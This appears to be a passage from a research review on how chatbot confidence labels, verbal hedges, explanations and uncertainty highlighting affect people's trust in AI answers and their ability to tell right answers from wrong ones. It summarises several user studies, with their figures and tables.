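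Agents can also keep a confident but wrong peer from winning a debate by ignoring its stated confidence. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), each agent looks up earlier debates that resemble the current one and checks how often each of its peers was right in them. It labels a peer's answer high-confidence only if that peer was right often enough, and otherwise leaves the answer unlabeled. An agent therefore can't earn the label just by sounding sure, but the method needs a store of past debates with known outcomes.

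## What people do with the confidence and explanations they are shown

A confidence indicator slightly changes a person's first impression of an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States in 2025. Each person in the experiment saw a screenshot of one question and a right or wrong answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most answers came with an indicator: a "high" or "low" confidence label in one of two designs, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons with a confident or cautious sentence. People rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

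People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. So people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and the confidence indicator affected their ratings as much as an error did.

The table shows effects on trust as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small).

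| Comparison | Before people knew whether the answer was right | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence label against percentage | 0.13 | No significant effect of indicator type |
| Source icons against percentage | 0.16 | No significant effect of indicator type |
| Right answer against wrong answer | 0.08 | 1.94 |

Unsurprisingly, the indicators stopped mattering once people knew whether the answer was right. Trust did fall further after high-confidence answers (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41 points), averaged across right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that confidence indicators err on the side of caution, but some of the extra fall probably cancels the initial boost.

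The experiment shows that people follow a confidence indicator slightly, but it doesn't show whether an accurate one would help them. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the indicator gave no information about which answers were right. Participants also rated the answers without having to act on them.

### What "85%" and "possible" mean to a reader

A more basic problem in the interviews was that people understood the percentages differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Even a perfectly calibrated "85%" would mislead anyone who read it that way. Several people switched between meanings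 during a single interview.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment, initial trust was lowest with percentages. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health advice, but asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer.

Ulmer and colleagues review older research on conversations between people, which found that speakers tend to prefer words for uncertainty and listeners tend to prefer numbers. But how listeners interpret the words depends on what is at stake. They took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Numbers can also mislead, because people treat round ones as approximate and others as precise, so a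 chatbot that states 87% may seem to have calculated it.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people trusted them less, agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

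The improvement seems to have come from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges can't have helped by identifying the errors. They probably made people more careful in general. A pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, is consistent with this. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of the others, though the study had only six participants.

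### The gap between what models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) measured how much of a model's doubt readers pick up. In the study, 301 participants read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the token probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

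In a second experiment, the models had to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and give a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed these phrases closely, but it also rose with the length of the explanation. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase and the answer.

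The models were told to sound unsure whether or not they were, so some of their reasons for doubt were spurious. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When told to sound unsure, it said that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision, which is irrelevant to the question.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the hedge matched the model's token probability. This simulated a model whose stated doubt is accurate, and people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But people did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, because they had no way of finding a better answer when they doubted the model's. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one,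 they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

People can also judge a model's uncertainty by comparing its answers to the same prompt. Some participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) saw ten such answers and took agreement among them as a sign of accuracy, though a model can repeat a mistake.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

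An explanation usually gives reasons for an answer, and readers may accept them whether or not the answer is right. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a 2025 experiment with 308 people, tested this with factual questions. According to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent.

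Palod and colleagues then compared different kinds of explanation. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Few of the graduates could solve these problems themselves. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
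|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

The last column doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that full reasoning made them accept more answers of both kinds. Full reasoning helped just as much, since people accepted more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, and only by four points.

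Two-sided arguments are still the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is the main danger. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted is only about one standard error. Also, a different model wrote the arguments against every answer, including the correct ones, so they weren't reports of R1's own doubts.

People did not judge answers more accurately when they felt an explanation had helped. When they found R1's full reasoning helpful for understanding how it reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Readers' rankings of CLUE's explanations were also a poor guide to how faithful the explanations were.

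*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model clearly helped people answer questions from the American law-school entrance test. People got 72.5% right with the explanations, 48.5% when they saw only the AI's prediction, and 47.0% when they saw both its prediction and its probabilities. The AI alone got 60% right. With the explanations, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones.

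The type of question may explain why this result was so much better. People can check an argument about a logic question using only what is on the page, but they need outside knowledge to check a drug dose. Even so, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

### Whether marking the doubtful part helps people check it

Few experiments have tested whether people check the right thing when a system tells them which part of an answer is doubtful. The two most relevant, both from 2026, had mixed results.

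*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) borrowed much of its design from the 2024 hedging study. Its 192 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which gave wrong answers to half of them. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no measure of doubt, another saw a single score, a third saw a diagram that scored each argument for or against the answer, and a fourth saw the text with low-probability words shaded red.

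| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure of doubt | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, so the single score didn't improve it as first-person hedges had. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often overall (73.0%, up from 67.4%), perhaps because the unshaded words seemed reliable. The increase was similar for right and wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which word-level cues instead reduced reliance on wrong answers, but they took extra time and didn't reliably improve people's decisions about when to rely on the model.

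People who saw a score for each argument searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no measure of doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that the scores replaced independent checking, but the scores may have mostly prevented searches that weren't needed. People who saw scores searched on 33.9% of questions when the model was wrong and 15.7% when it was right, while people without scores searched about equally often in both cases.

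But searching didn't guarantee a correct answer. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong. The study also can't show whether naming the real weak point helps, because it didn't test whether the errors were in the doubtful words and arguments.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Eighteen people each had to check two long AI-written texts before handing them to a teammate, with a limit of five checks per text. For one text, they saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. For the other, they used U-Lens, which marks particular words, sentences or relations between facts, ranks them by priority, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Both displays used the same estimates of factual support for individual sentences.

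| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Quality of the handoff note, from 0 to 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. (The averages for wasted checks are possible with 16 people but not with 18, so some data may be missing.) U-Lens clearly helped people find passages worth checking. Nearly all of those passages contained errors, but people misjudged more than a quarter of them.

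U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, so the explanations may have contributed less than the ranking. Still, 17 of the 18 participants said the detailed notes helped them identify what was in question, and ten said the system helped them phrase a question or decide what to look for. They were less inclined to follow its advice on how to check, choosing the main recommended action in 43 of 90 cases. The study gave no group equally fluent explanations that pointed to the wrong passage, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a bad diagnosis.

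Marking some passages also draws attention away from the rest. Six participants worried that they were reading in fragments or losing their overall understanding of the text. One said that if U-Lens failed to mark a sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues counted checks wasted on correct passages, but didn't report how many errors remained in the texts that people handed over.
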